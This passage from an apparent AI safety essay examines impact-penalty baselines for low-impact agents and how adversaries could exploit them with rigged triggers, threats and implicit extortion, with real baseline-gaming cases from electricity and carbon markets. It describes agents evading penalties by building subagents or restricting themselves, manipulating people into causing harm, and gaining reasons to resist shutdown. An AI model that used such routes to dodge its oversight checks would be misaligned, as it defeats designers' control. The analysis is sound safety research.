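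Naiff and Goel worry most about an agent that reverses old changes, since other people may have made decisions that rely on them. Suppose the robot props up a sagging floor on its first day, and a tenant later installs machinery there. In the baseline, which leaves out the robot's actions, the floor collapses and the machinery never arrives. An absolute measure therefore gives the robot a reason to remove both the prop and the machinery.

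### The door left open

The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, so the agent has no incentive to offset it later. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door before it leaves, but the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so.

With inaction rollouts, the agent gets the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. One step later, it is outside with the door open, and the vase would break if the agent now did nothing, so the broken vase has become the default. Leaving for the store adds no penalty, and closing the door would take an extra step without removing the earlier penalty. In an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

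Without rollouts, the agent may receive no penalty for the vase at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* defines the attainable utility penalty this way, comparing each action only with a baseline action such as doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* makes a similar one-step comparison but aims to penalize only harmful effects.

If one of the auxiliary goals is to keep the vase whole, opening the door hardly changes the value the agent could attain for that goal, because an agent pursuing it would close the door again. The penalty for opening the door is therefore close to zero. At the next step, the vase breaks whether the agent leaves or does nothing, so the difference is exactly zero. The agent gets no penalty for the broken vase at either step. If the penalty uses the absolute difference, the agent would even be penalized for closing the door,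 because that leaves it better able to keep the vase whole than doing nothing would.

### A trigger on a step the task requires

An adversary can exploit this by attaching a slow accident to something the robot has to do in every task. Suppose opening the warehouse gate starts a winch that will soon drop k crates unless somebody pulls a lever beside the gate. The time spent pulling the lever lowers the robot's reward by 1. If we ignore discounting, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the robot for the crates when it opens the gate.

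| Crates on the winch | Open the gate and drive on | Open the gate and pull the lever | What the robot does | Crates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 | Drives on | 1 |
| 3 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | Drives on | 3 |
| 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | −3 | Stays in its dock | 0 |

With four or more crates, this is the trap that paralyzes the robot. An adversary who wants damage instead would hang up only three, and could replace them after each delivery. Ten deliveries would then destroy thirty crates, all of which the robot could have saved by pulling a lever. With the inaction baseline, pulling the lever is worth 9 however many crates are on the winch, because none of them breaks.

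A slower winch can destroy more crates because its load may fall after the robot measures its impact. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues compared the two branches at the ninth time step. If a robot counts broken crates at a fixed moment like this and the winch drops its load later, the robot gets no penalty for opening the gate, even with a hundred crates on the winch. By the time the fall is near enough for the robot to count, it is already part of the default.

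Discounted rollouts have no such cut-off, but they give distant damage little weight. With a discount of 0.99, a fall 300 steps away has a weight of about 0.05. Twenty crates then add a penalty of about 3, so the robot keeps driving.

### Building a second machine

Stuart Armstrong found a more general weakness in the stepwise baseline. While the agent does nothing, its actual state matches its baseline state, so its penalty is zero however impact is measured. An agent that can build a second machine, called a subagent, to do its job can then stay idle and let the subagent do anything. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that this defeats every impact measure, including the one with billions of variables from Armstrong's earlier paper with Levinstein. The argument assumes a world without chance.

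Only the steps that create the subagent could still incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows how an agent might avoid that too. In the grid world of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the task is to get any robot onto a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get a robot onto a red button. The agent builds a subagent without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever it likes, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the agent's fastest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so building the subagent incurs no penalty.

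Krakovna objected in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the acting branch includes the subagent's later actions. The agent would then get a penalty for creating the subagent, if the designers choose auxiliary rewards that the subagent's behaviour affects. Armstrong replied that this penalty also has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job another way. A subagent can control its effects very precisely, so building one may incur a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action.

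In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong suggested that a subagent could keep the auxiliary values at their baseline levels whenever the agent behaved as the rollout assumes. The agent could then take some nearly harmless action to signal that it was behaving differently, and the subagent could ignore almost all restrictions. Krakovna doubted that a subagent could keep all those values at baseline unless it did nothing. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* accepts that the trick fails if the agent is idle in the rollout, because the agent is then idle in reality too and the subagent cannot tell the rollout from reality. The rollout then works like an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

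With the inaction baseline, the agent can't use a subagent to avoid penalties for changes in the world itself, such as broken crates, or for losses in its own abilities, which relative reachability measures. But if the measure penalizes gains in the agent's abilities, the agent can use a subagent to avoid most of the penalty.

Armstrong illustrates this with a short corridor that runs past the red button. The agent would be penalized for walking down it, because standing near the button makes the button easier to press, so it has to take a long detour. A subagent can use the corridor without a penalty, since the measure depends only on what the agent itself could do, and the agent is still far away. To avoid the penalty this way, the agent must give up control of the subagent it has released. If it could shout "go south" and be obeyed, it could press the red button through the subagent, and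 the penalty would return.

Counting the subagent's abilities as well seems natural, but it requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong compares the subagent to a boulder rolling past the button. The boulder's path is fixed by its momentum and the subagent's by its program, so it is unclear why a measure should count what the subagent could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

### A helper from outside

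Suppose an outsider leaves a finished helper in the warehouse, so the robot doesn't have to build one. The helper makes the robot's delivery by the short aisle and crushes five crates on the way. The robot earns its 10 no matter who makes the delivery, just as Armstrong's agent is rewarded when any robot reaches the blue button. The robot's penalty depends on how the helper starts.

| How the helper starts | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
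|---|---|---|---|
| The robot switches it on | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| It starts by itself unless the robot stops it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot has to switch the helper on, rollouts and the inaction baseline both work as intended. The delivery is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot declines it. But if the helper starts by itself, it crushes the crates even when the robot does nothing, and the robot can collect 10 from its dock. The inaction baseline therefore penalizes harm from a subagent that the agent builds, at least with a measure that counts crates, but not harm from one that an outsider has already set to run.

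It is reasonable not to penalize the robot for this damage, which it did not cause, but the robot now has a reason to leave the helper running. If it stopped the helper, it would save five crates but earn nothing for them, and it would have to make the delivery itself by the long route, earning 9. If the penalty were based on an absolute difference, stopping the helper would also add 15 to it. Designers could reward only deliveries that the robot makes itself, but the helper would still clear the short aisle, and the robot could then earn 10 by using that aisle.

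Armstrong also points out that the agent doesn't need a subagent if it restricts its own future actions. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach the button from the corridor. An outsider could also impose such a restriction on the robot. If the penalty for gaining abilities normally keeps the robot away from a cage of power tools, an outsider could jam its gripper, and the robot could then use the aisle beside the cage without penalty.

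### Paying for the finished state

Whether an agent should undo something depends on why it did it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the means of completing a task from its consequences. The agent should close the door again because it opened it only to reach the store, but it should leave the vase off the belt because removing the vase was the task. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both actions, while the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to undo either. Designers who want the agent to clean up delayed effects therefore risk making it undo its task as well.

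Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and changing the task reward so that the agent receives reward in every state where the task remains complete. In the crusher example, the robot might receive 4 for each step on which the crate is safe, instead of a single reward of 10. After the penalty of 3, it gains 1 per step, so it has no reason to put the crate back.

An adversary could respond by chaining a second crate to the first. Rescuing one then means rescuing both, so the penalty rises to 6 per step and the robot does better by putting them back. The designers could raise the reward to 7, but the robot would then crush an unrelated crate if a single rescue required it, because it would still gain 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 per step.

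This illustrates the first of three objections from Lindner and colleagues. The second is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of reaching or staying in the finished state. The third is that many tasks, such as a warehouse robot making deliveries all day, have no finished state because the agent collects rewards throughout.

Their third objection is that the agent gains a new reason to avoid shutdown. With a single reward, it has nothing more to gain once the crate is safe. With a reward of 7 and a penalty of 3 per step, it gains 4 for every step it stays on, so it loses 200 if it is switched off 50 steps early. An adversary could therefore endanger a crate just before a maintenance shutdown to give the robot a reason to resist. An absolute measure may penalize the robot for avoiding shutdown, but the designers have just raised the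 reward to outweigh penalties.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. Everything the goal state causes would count as a consequence of the task. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo its other effects. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state. An adversary could also attach harm to the goal itself, for example by putting a pressure plate under the delivery point so that the weight of a delivered crate opens a water valve. The flood would count as a consequence of the delivery, so the robot would have to let it run.

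Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did months ago. They think some unwanted offsetting within the period may be tolerable, and they acknowledge that the comparison would miss effects after the period. If an adversary knew the period was ten steps, it could endanger a crate at the beginning so that the robot would rescue it and then put it back in danger. The measure also would not penalize the robot for starting a winch that took eleven steps to drop its load.

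## Do threats work on a low-impact agent?

An adversary can stage harm without rigging a gate or a winch. Suppose somebody tells the robot that they will smash five crates if it makes a delivery, and the robot believes them. The crates are then broken on the acting branch and whole on the baseline branch, so the delivery is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the robot stays in its dock. Five crates on a shelf wired to the gate would have exactly the same effect, because the penalty depends on which crates break and not on who or what breaks them. (The warehouse figures are again deductions from the published definitions.)

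*Moral Coercion* (Bazargan, 2014) describes similar cases involving people. One villain threatens to kill fifty hostages unless you kill her enemy. Another makes no threat or demand, but throws a bomb towards thirty children in an alley because she expects you to catch it and throw it in the only free direction, which is towards her enemy. Bazargan counts both cases as moral coercion, since each villain removes the option of saving everyone and relies on your conscience to make you choose the lesser harm. He calls this "hacking" a person's aims, because people in this position would serve their aims better if they did not have them. The same is true of the robot, whose penalty for broken crates puts the crates at risk, since nobody would threaten them to control a robot that had no such penalty.

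### What a threat can demand

The baseline determines which demands an adversary can enforce. Suppose the adversary demands a payment that costs the robot 4 and threatens to smash five crates if the robot doesn't pay.

| Demand | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop delivering | Stops: 0 beats −5 | Stops: 0 beats −5 |
| Pay me, whether you deliver or not | Pays and delivers: 6 beats −5 | Delivers without paying: 10 beats 6 |
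| Pay me whenever you deliver | Pays and delivers: 6 beats −5 | Pays and delivers: 6 beats −5 |

The demand for an unconditional payment fails under the inaction baselines. An idle robot would not have paid either, so the adversary smashes the crates in the baseline too, and refusing adds no penalty. Bazargan's hostage-taker would fail for the same reason, since she threatens to act if you do nothing.

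A threat against a low-impact agent works best when the adversary demands payment for letting the agent do its normal work. In the last row, she can demand any payment below 10, because the robot's only other choice is to stay idle, which is worth 0 to it.

### Turner's dilemma

Designers might try to avoid penalizing the robot for other people's decisions. Turner explored this in 2018 while trying to stop an early impact measure from causing interference.

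An inaction baseline fixes this when the agent makes a single choice. Over several turns, a person may see what the agent does and respond, and the agent then incurs a penalty for that response. Turner's next version therefore compares the outcome with a world in which the agent does nothing but the person behaves as if they had seen it act. The person's reaction then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

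This still fails when the agent's action makes the reaction possible. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. If the person could not have reached the vase in its original position, the vase stays whole in the imagined world, and the agent gets the penalty for the person's decision. Turner's final version makes a separate comparison at each step and penalizes an effect only if it depends on the agent's action at that step and also occurs, at the same moment, when the agent carries out its whole plan. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it gets no penalty, because the vase never breaks.

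Turner found a dilemma even when assuming that the agent could predict everything perfectly and identify every other agent around it. A measure that counts other people's reactions gives the agent a reason to restrain them, but if the measure leaves those reactions out, the agent can get people to do the damage for it, for instance by threatening them. Turner could not see how to distinguish forcing somebody at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something that happens to lead them to break it, at least without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Turner guessed that a solution, if there is one, might use something like the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit for a joint result among the people who produced it.

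Krakovna agreed that an exemption for human reactions would encourage manipulation, but doubted the other half of the dilemma. Keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for their reactions might avoid influencing them too much. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count stopping people as an effect without strongly encouraging offsetting. Krakovna thought the real trade-off might be between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but allows manipulation, the inaction baseline does the reverse, and some combination might avoid both.

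Krakovna also suggested extending the exemption from people to any process that reacts to the agent. The rigged gate would then no longer constrain the robot, because the gate's wire also reacts to what the robot does. But a conveyor belt reacts too when the robot puts a vase on it, so an exemption this broad would leave very little to penalize.

### What the dilemma offers an adversary

Suppose first that the robot's penalty includes other people's reactions. A forklift driver has orders to break up five crates for firewood as soon as the next delivery arrives, which makes the delivery worth −5 to the robot. If the robot can lock the driver in the break room, and doing so lowers its score by only 1, the delivery is worth 9. Someone who wants the robot to lock the driver up therefore only has to issue those orders.

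Krakovna's objection is strong here. If locking up the driver has a penalty above 9, the robot stays idle, however many crates the driver would have broken. The objection is weaker when the baseline is the starting state and the driver will break the crates whatever the robot does. The penalty must then exceed 14 to stop the robot from locking up the driver when five crates are at stake, and 59 when there are twenty.

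If the measure leaves out other people's reactions, the threat to smash five crates has no effect and the delivery is worth its full 10. But an adversary who wants certain crates destroyed may still be able to get the robot to arrange it, just by stacking them in the short aisle. The robot won't crush them itself, because that would be worth −5. If it can issue work orders, it can tell a worker to clear the aisle with the crusher. It gets no penalty for what the worker does, and it earns 10 by the short route instead of 9 by the long one.

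A robot with this exemption resembles what Bazargan calls an absolutist, someone who will not do harm even to prevent a greater harm by somebody else. Absolutists are hard to coerce, but Bazargan notes that some care about how much harm they themselves do over time, so a villain can threaten to make them do more later. An adversary could threaten to push the robot into ten crates tomorrow unless it crushes one now. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty of 3 for every crate its own wheels break, the robot would give in, since crushing one crate incurs a penalty of 3 instead of 30.

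The agent might also make threats itself. A commenter on one of Turner's later proposals worried that a threat could be the lowest-impact way to reach a goal, because making one hardly changes the physical world. Turner answered that if the agent gained power over people by threatening them, its attainable utility penalty would rise. This is true only if the measure counts gains as well as losses.

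### Armstrong's scrambler

An adversary can make a threat out of any event that the impact measure wrongly treats as large, even one that would do no real damage. Armstrong found an example in Turner's early version of attainable utility preservation.

Armstrong imagined a scrambler, a device between the agent and the world that changes each of the agent's actions into a different one. The agent knows the device's rule, so it can always choose the action that will come out as the one it wants, and switching the scrambler on changes almost nothing. But the penalty for switching it on is huge, because the penalty calculation assumes that the agent will do nothing afterwards, and the scrambler turns doing nothing into a series of arbitrary actions.

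Turner objected that the scrambler does prevent the agent from following its programmed plan of doing nothing. Armstrong accepted this, but thought the example showed that the measure was tracking something slightly different from impact. Armstrong did not expect this to cause bad behaviour, "except maybe under blackmail", where somebody offers to keep the scrambler off in return for a favour.

That was a tentative aside, and the blackmail would probably fail as Armstrong described it. The scrambler turns on if the agent ignores the blackmailer and does nothing, so a running scrambler is part of the baseline and ignoring the demand incurs no penalty. Complying would incur one, because the scrambler would then be off only on the branch where the agent acts. The blackmailer would do better to turn the scrambler on only if the agent works without complying, as in the last row of the table.

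### Punishment without a threat

An agent that learns from experience can be extorted even if nobody states a threat. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls this implicit extortion. The extortionist does some damage whenever the agent fails to do what they want. The agent learns that refusing tends to end badly, so it starts to comply.

Christiano gives the example of a manipulator who runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may be unable to tell whether the backlash comes from the manipulator or from customers who dislike change, and either way it learns not to change the product.

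An extortionist can spend little on punishment because a trained agent rarely refuses to pay. Suppose the extortionist demands $100 on ten occasions. The agent has learned to pay, but like many learning algorithms it still explores, trying something else one time in ten. It refuses once, and the extortionist spends $500 on an attack that costs the agent $150. The other nine demands bring in $900, so the extortionist makes a $400 profit. The agent finds that refusing costs $150 and paying costs only $100, so it keeps paying.

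In general, Christiano finds that extortion is profitable when

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

where ε is the share of occasions on which the agent explores. Payment efficiency is what the extortionist gains for each dollar that compliance costs the agent, which is 1 for a cash payment. Destructive efficiency is the harm to the agent for each dollar the extortionist spends, here 150/500, or 0.3. The product is 0.3, well above the ε of 0.1. (The rule is an approximation for small ε. If the punishment only just outweighs the payment, the exact threshold is ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11.)

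An extortionist profits more from an agent that explores less. If the agent refused only one demand in a hundred, the extortionist would collect $9,900, spend $500 and keep $9,400.

Extortion takes the most effort at the beginning, when the agent seldom complies and the extortionist has to punish it constantly. The extortionist can avoid this by starting with rewards, since gaining a reward and avoiding a punishment are equivalent to the learner. Christiano suggests paying the agent $20 each time it sends $10, then gradually reducing the reward and introducing punishment once the habit has formed.

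A robot trained only on its task reward would lose no reward when somebody smashed a crate in the next aisle. An impact penalty gives the adversary an easy way to punish the robot. If they smash four crates after each delivery, the robot learns to stay idle. If it still tries a delivery one day in ten, the adversary has to smash only four crates every ten days to prevent the other nine deliveries.

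Agents that plan with a model of the world are vulnerable too, because they learn that deliveries lead to broken crates and plan accordingly. Christiano sees no simple remedy, since any system that learns cause and effect without understanding why runs this risk, and a system that refused to learn this way would be at a serious disadvantage. Designers have to consider who might want to manipulate a particular system and what leverage they have. But Christiano does not regard implicit extortion as an existential risk, because every agent can use it against every other.

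One commenter proposed a test in a simple grid world with two agents. The first can take 100 points from both agents, and the second can give the first 100 points but loses 10 points by doing so. Researchers could run the test with and without an impact penalty to find out how much easier the penalty makes extortion.

### Giving in today and giving in always

The robot stays idle because it judges one delivery at a time. Once the threat has been made, staying idle scores 0 and delivering scores −5. Giving in looks much worse as a policy, because it is the reason anyone makes threats.

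Suppose adversaries threaten a robot that always gives in every day, so it earns nothing. A robot that is known to refuse might still face a threat on some share q of days, from people who don't believe its reputation or who smash the crates out of spite. On those days it delivers anyway and gets −5. On the rest it gets 10. Its average is

10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q

which is better than 0 as long as q is below two thirds. If refusing deters nobody, q is 1 and the robot loses 5 a day. The argument for refusal therefore depends on adversaries being able to predict it.

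Christiano describes this difference in terms of decision theory. Causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best consequences, usually recommends paying an extortionist who is certain to carry out the threat. Updateless decision theory evaluates whole policies and typically recommends refusing, because a policy of paying gives extortionists a reason to make threats. If extortionists choose targets based on past behaviour, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to refuse, to protect its reputation. A standard reinforcement learner probably would not learn to do this, because the harm from a bad reputation appears too slowly for the learner to connect it with any one payment.

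The agent also has to recognize a threat to refuse it, and implicit extortion prevents this. Vindictiveness partly protects people, because it makes them resist even when giving in would harm them less. But Christiano thinks that they too are clearly vulnerable when they don't notice the extortion.

Refusing may also be unfair, because other people bear the harm. If q is one half, the robot's policy earns 2.5 a day on average and destroys 2.5 of somebody's crates. Bazargan offers a more limited defence of refusal that does not depend on deterrence. If a coercer intends the harm that a victim would do by giving in, the victim should weigh that harm as heavily as an intentional one. Giving in is therefore harder to justify than choosing the same lesser evil after an accident. But this doesn't justify refusing no matter how much harm follows, and Bazargan accepts that people are sometimes obliged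 to give in.

### Threats and weather

A robot that refuses to give in to threats should still stop for ordinary dangers, so it has to tell the two apart. One of Christiano's readers argued that the distinction is unclear because rain "threatens" to soak anyone without an umbrella, and people learn to carry one just as they learn to pay extortionists. Christiano replied that a person makes a threat because they expect it to change your behaviour, whereas it rains whether or not you own an umbrella. He also proposed testing whether you are better off when other people expect you to pay, as you are with trading partners, or worse off, as you are with extortionists.

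The wire between the gate and the shelf counts as a threat under this test, even though nobody has spoken, because the adversary fitted it expecting the robot to stop. A shelf loosened by damp is a natural hazard, but the robot may see the same thing in both cases. Bazargan makes this point with a second version of the alley example, in which an old bomb rolls off a roof by accident and the person below cannot know that nobody threw it.

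If the robot cannot tell threats from natural hazards, it needs a single rule for both. Suppose refusing to stop deters every threat. A robot that always drives on then gains 10 for each threat it deters and loses 5 for each natural hazard, compared with a robot that always stops. It does better only if it deters more than one threat for every two natural hazards, and in most warehouses natural hazards such as loose shelves are surely more common than threats.

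The threat "I will bring down the shelf if you pass" and the warning "the shelf will fall if you pass" have the same effect on a robot's impact penalty if the robot believes them equally. Morally, they seem different. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. A robot that refuses threats as a policy would have to respond differently to the two claims, so a bluffing adversary would present the threat as a warning.

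### Threats and offers

If the carpenter will mend five broken crates only if the robot stays idle, the robot's delivery is also worth −5. Most people would call the carpenter's proposal an offer. Philosophers usually separate threats from offers by asking whether the proposal makes its recipient worse off. The answer depends on the point of comparison, which they also call a baseline.

*Coercive Offers* discusses Steiner's (1975) formal test for distinguishing offers from threats. Let a be the value to the recipient of complying, b the value of not complying, and n the value of what would have happened without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if a > b = n and a threat if n > a > b. Suppose the owner values each usable crate at 3 and a delivery at 10.

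| Proposal | Comply (a) | Deliver anyway (b) | No proposal (n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smash five crates if the robot delivers, as scored by the robot | 0 | −5 | 10 | Threat |
| Mend five crates if it stays idle, as scored by the robot | 0 | −5 | 10 | Threat |
| Mend five crates if it stays idle, as valued by the owner | 15 | 10 | 10 | Offer |

The carpenter's proposal is therefore an offer to the owner but a threat to the robot. *Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's test because a proposal can be an offer even if the recipient would rather turn it down. That is a fair objection to the definition of an offer, but it doesn't change the robot's calculation.

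The test also assumes we know what would have happened without the proposal. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shows why this is not enough. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes two baselines that Nozick applies to this case. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so the proposal counts as a threat.

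The moral baseline does not always take priority. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 suddenly demands an unpleasant task as well. Nozick judges this case by what the addict has come to expect. But expectations can also be a poor guide. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a worse offer rather than threatening them.

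The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys other baselines that later philosophers have tried. Michael Gorr would always use the baseline the recipient prefers, but workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who threatened to fire shirkers would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer asks whether the proposal would leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on whether it would violate their rights. David Zimmerman uses the world without the proposer's interference. If an employer stops a destitute islander from leaving and then offers them work for very low pay, Zimmerman compares the job with what the islander could have had by leaving.

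Suppose a carpenter secretly breaks the five crates and then offers to mend them. Mending them is a gain compared with the warehouse as the robot found it. But Zimmerman's baseline is the warehouse as it would have been if the carpenter had never entered, and compared with that, mending the crates only restores what the owner already had.

None of the standard impact baselines reflects what people are owed. The inaction baselines include whatever the adversary has promised to do if the robot stays idle. Suppose a vandal has smashed five crates every morning for a year and now promises to stop on any day when the robot does not deliver. The robot's penalty for delivering is the same as with the honest carpenter, because in both cases an idle robot leads to five more whole crates.

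A robot that refused every proposal of this form would also refuse a supervisor who says "stop, or I will switch you off", whom it should obey. Kiener notes that on moralized accounts of coercion, only illegitimate proposals coerce, whereas on other accounts a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot coerces him legitimately. *Are Markets Coercive?*, which introduces a recent journal article, rejects the moralized approach and proposes identifying coercion without moral judgements, then evaluating by degrees how much it matters. On any of these accounts, somebody has to judge whether the supervisor and the vandal are entitled to do what they propose.

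Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without taking account of human values. Threats support that view, since the robot cannot distinguish the vandal from the carpenter without information that the crates should have been whole all along.

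## What evidence is there that reference points get manipulated?

The carpenter and the vandal are hypothetical. A limited search of preprints up to late 2026 found no experiment that tested an agent with an impact penalty against a deliberate adversary. But companies have manipulated baselines for money, and investigators have recorded in detail how some of them did it.

### Experiments without an adversary

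In the published tests, anything that disturbs the agent's surroundings follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the agent's penalty works. The sushi belt and the vase belt move only one way, and the spawners in SafeLife produce new cells at random.

The tests are still relevant because if a conveyor belt leads an agent to put a rescued vase back in danger, somebody who installs the same belt on purpose should get the same result. They therefore provide some experimental support for attacks that exploit interference or offsetting, but none for penalty laundering, threats or the gate wired to a shelf. Those attacks need something that reacts to the agent, such as a person who smashes crates only if the robot stays idle, and none of these test worlds contains anything that does.

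A real attacker would also have to find out which baseline the agent uses, work out what the agent will predict, and have the resources to stage the situation. The researchers avoided these problems because they wrote both the environment and the penalty, and they often gave the agent a perfect model. An agent with a poorer model might miss an elaborate trap or respond to a crude fake, and the gridworld results don't show which is more likely.

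The side-effects test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains only an agent and a box to push, so it cannot show what happens when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues got attainable utility to work in SafeLife in 2020, but nobody was trying to exploit it there either.

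The closest recent work treats the agent's own operator as the adversary. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists five ways an operator could lower the toll in the insurance scheme described earlier. One is to choose the safe default after seeing the toll, which the contract already forbids. An operator could also split a large action into small ones, spread it over several accounts, or insure a reliable model and then deploy a worse one. Chen leaves attacks by outsiders, such as malicious users, to other safeguards.

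Some data exist on the fifth method, which is to use a model whose output is often unreadable to the software that prices its actions. An unreadable action has no effect, so a careless insurer would record it as a safe default with no toll. In one set of refund tasks, Kimi K2.5 produced invalid actions about 36% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested, though these were ordinary failures and not a strategy. Chen calculates that an operator gains from such failures only if the average toll exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of a failed one. This condition is hard to meet, because an action worth less than its toll is not worth attempting.

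### Paper mills and a baseball park

Electricity grid operators pay some customers to use less power when demand is high. They cannot measure power that a customer did not use, so they estimate what the customer would have used and pay for the difference between this baseline and the meter reading. Customers can therefore earn money by using less power or by raising the baseline.

ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern United States, started a programme of this kind in 2005. *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from FERC, the federal regulator of US electricity markets, describes how the baseline was set. The operator averaged a new customer's load for each hour of the day over its first five business days. It then updated this baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could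 therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, needed about 20 megawatts and generated some of that itself. On its five baseline days in July 2007, it ran a generator about 3 megawatts below the usual level, but only between seven in the morning and six in the evening, the hours that counted toward the baseline. It bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000, which raised its purchases during those hours from about 16 megawatts to about 19.

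The mill then turned the generator back up. On almost every working day for the next six months, it offered to cut its consumption at the lowest permitted price, $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted, and the baseline fell only from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts. On the first day, the operator paid $5,015 for a supposed reduction while the mill ran normally. Payments totaled $445,901, of which Lincoln received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent raising the baseline. FERC ordered Lincoln to repay its share with interest and to pay a $5 million penalty.

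Lincoln admitted turning the generator down but denied that this was fraud. It argued that the generator had been reducing the mill's demand on the grid all along, so the right comparison was the mill with the generator off. FERC answered that the mill only had to operate as it routinely would. The argument was convenient for Lincoln, but designers of low-impact agents also have to choose what to compare against. The inaction baseline uses a world in which the agent had never acted, much as Lincoln wanted FERC to use a mill with its generator off.

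Another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, used the same method on a larger scale, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). It normally generated almost all of the 95 megawatts it used. During the baseline week it cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought replacement power for $120,000, which it expected to earn back within a week. New England's electricity customers then paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened, and Rumford received $2.84 million of it.

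An energy consultancy had proposed the plan for 5% of the revenue. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, and the consultancy assured them it was. Rumford later admitted the facts without admitting or denying fraud. It agreed to a $10 million penalty on top of repayment, but FERC settled for repayment plus $200,000 because Rumford was bankrupt. FERC also imposed penalties of $7.5 million on the consultancy and $1.25 million on its managing partner, as reported in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

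ISO New England's market monitor referred the Rumford case to FERC. In January 2008, the company that had enrolled both mills wrote to customers that some of them might have raised their usage while their baselines were being set. ISO New England thought rewriting the baseline formula could take more than a year, so in February it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 instead. The increase was meant to reduce the number of offers it accepted and let it update baselines more often, and it never accepted another offer from Lincoln.

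A baseline taken from the last few hours leaves less time for manipulation, but it can still be raised at short notice. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, allowed companies to measure a customer's load reduction during an emergency against its load in the two hours before. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise, a company that managed such reductions for the Maryland Stadium Authority. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could before an event.

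On September 24, 2010, PJM announced an emergency that would start in two hours. People in Baltimore then told PJM that they had seen the lights come on at the Camden Yards baseball park, although the home team had no game there that day. A programme meant to relieve an overloaded grid had given the stadium a reason to use more power just before an emergency.

PJM noticed the irregular readings in time, so neither Enerwise nor the stadium earned anything from the inflated load in 2010. Enerwise neither admitted nor denied the violations, but agreed to pay $780,000 and spend another $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls. It also gave up $20,726 in profits for a different reason. It had promised PJM a reduction that depended on running two backup generators at once, which the stadium could not do reliably. PJM later closed the programme, but FERC does not connect this with the case.

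### Waste gas in Russia

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, a project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it prevented from being emitted. A country that bought the credit could emit a tonne more. Three projects at two Russian chemical sites earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which escapes when factories produce it. Both are extremely powerful greenhouse gases. In mid-2011 a credit sold for more than €10, well above the cost of destroying the gas.

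The baseline was what the plants would have emitted without the project. If the baseline assumed that a plant would have released all its waste gas, the plant could earn more credits by producing more of the gas and destroying it. The original method included safeguards against this. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the projects dropped the safeguards in June 2011 and applied the new calculation retroactively from January 2010. The third project never had safeguards.

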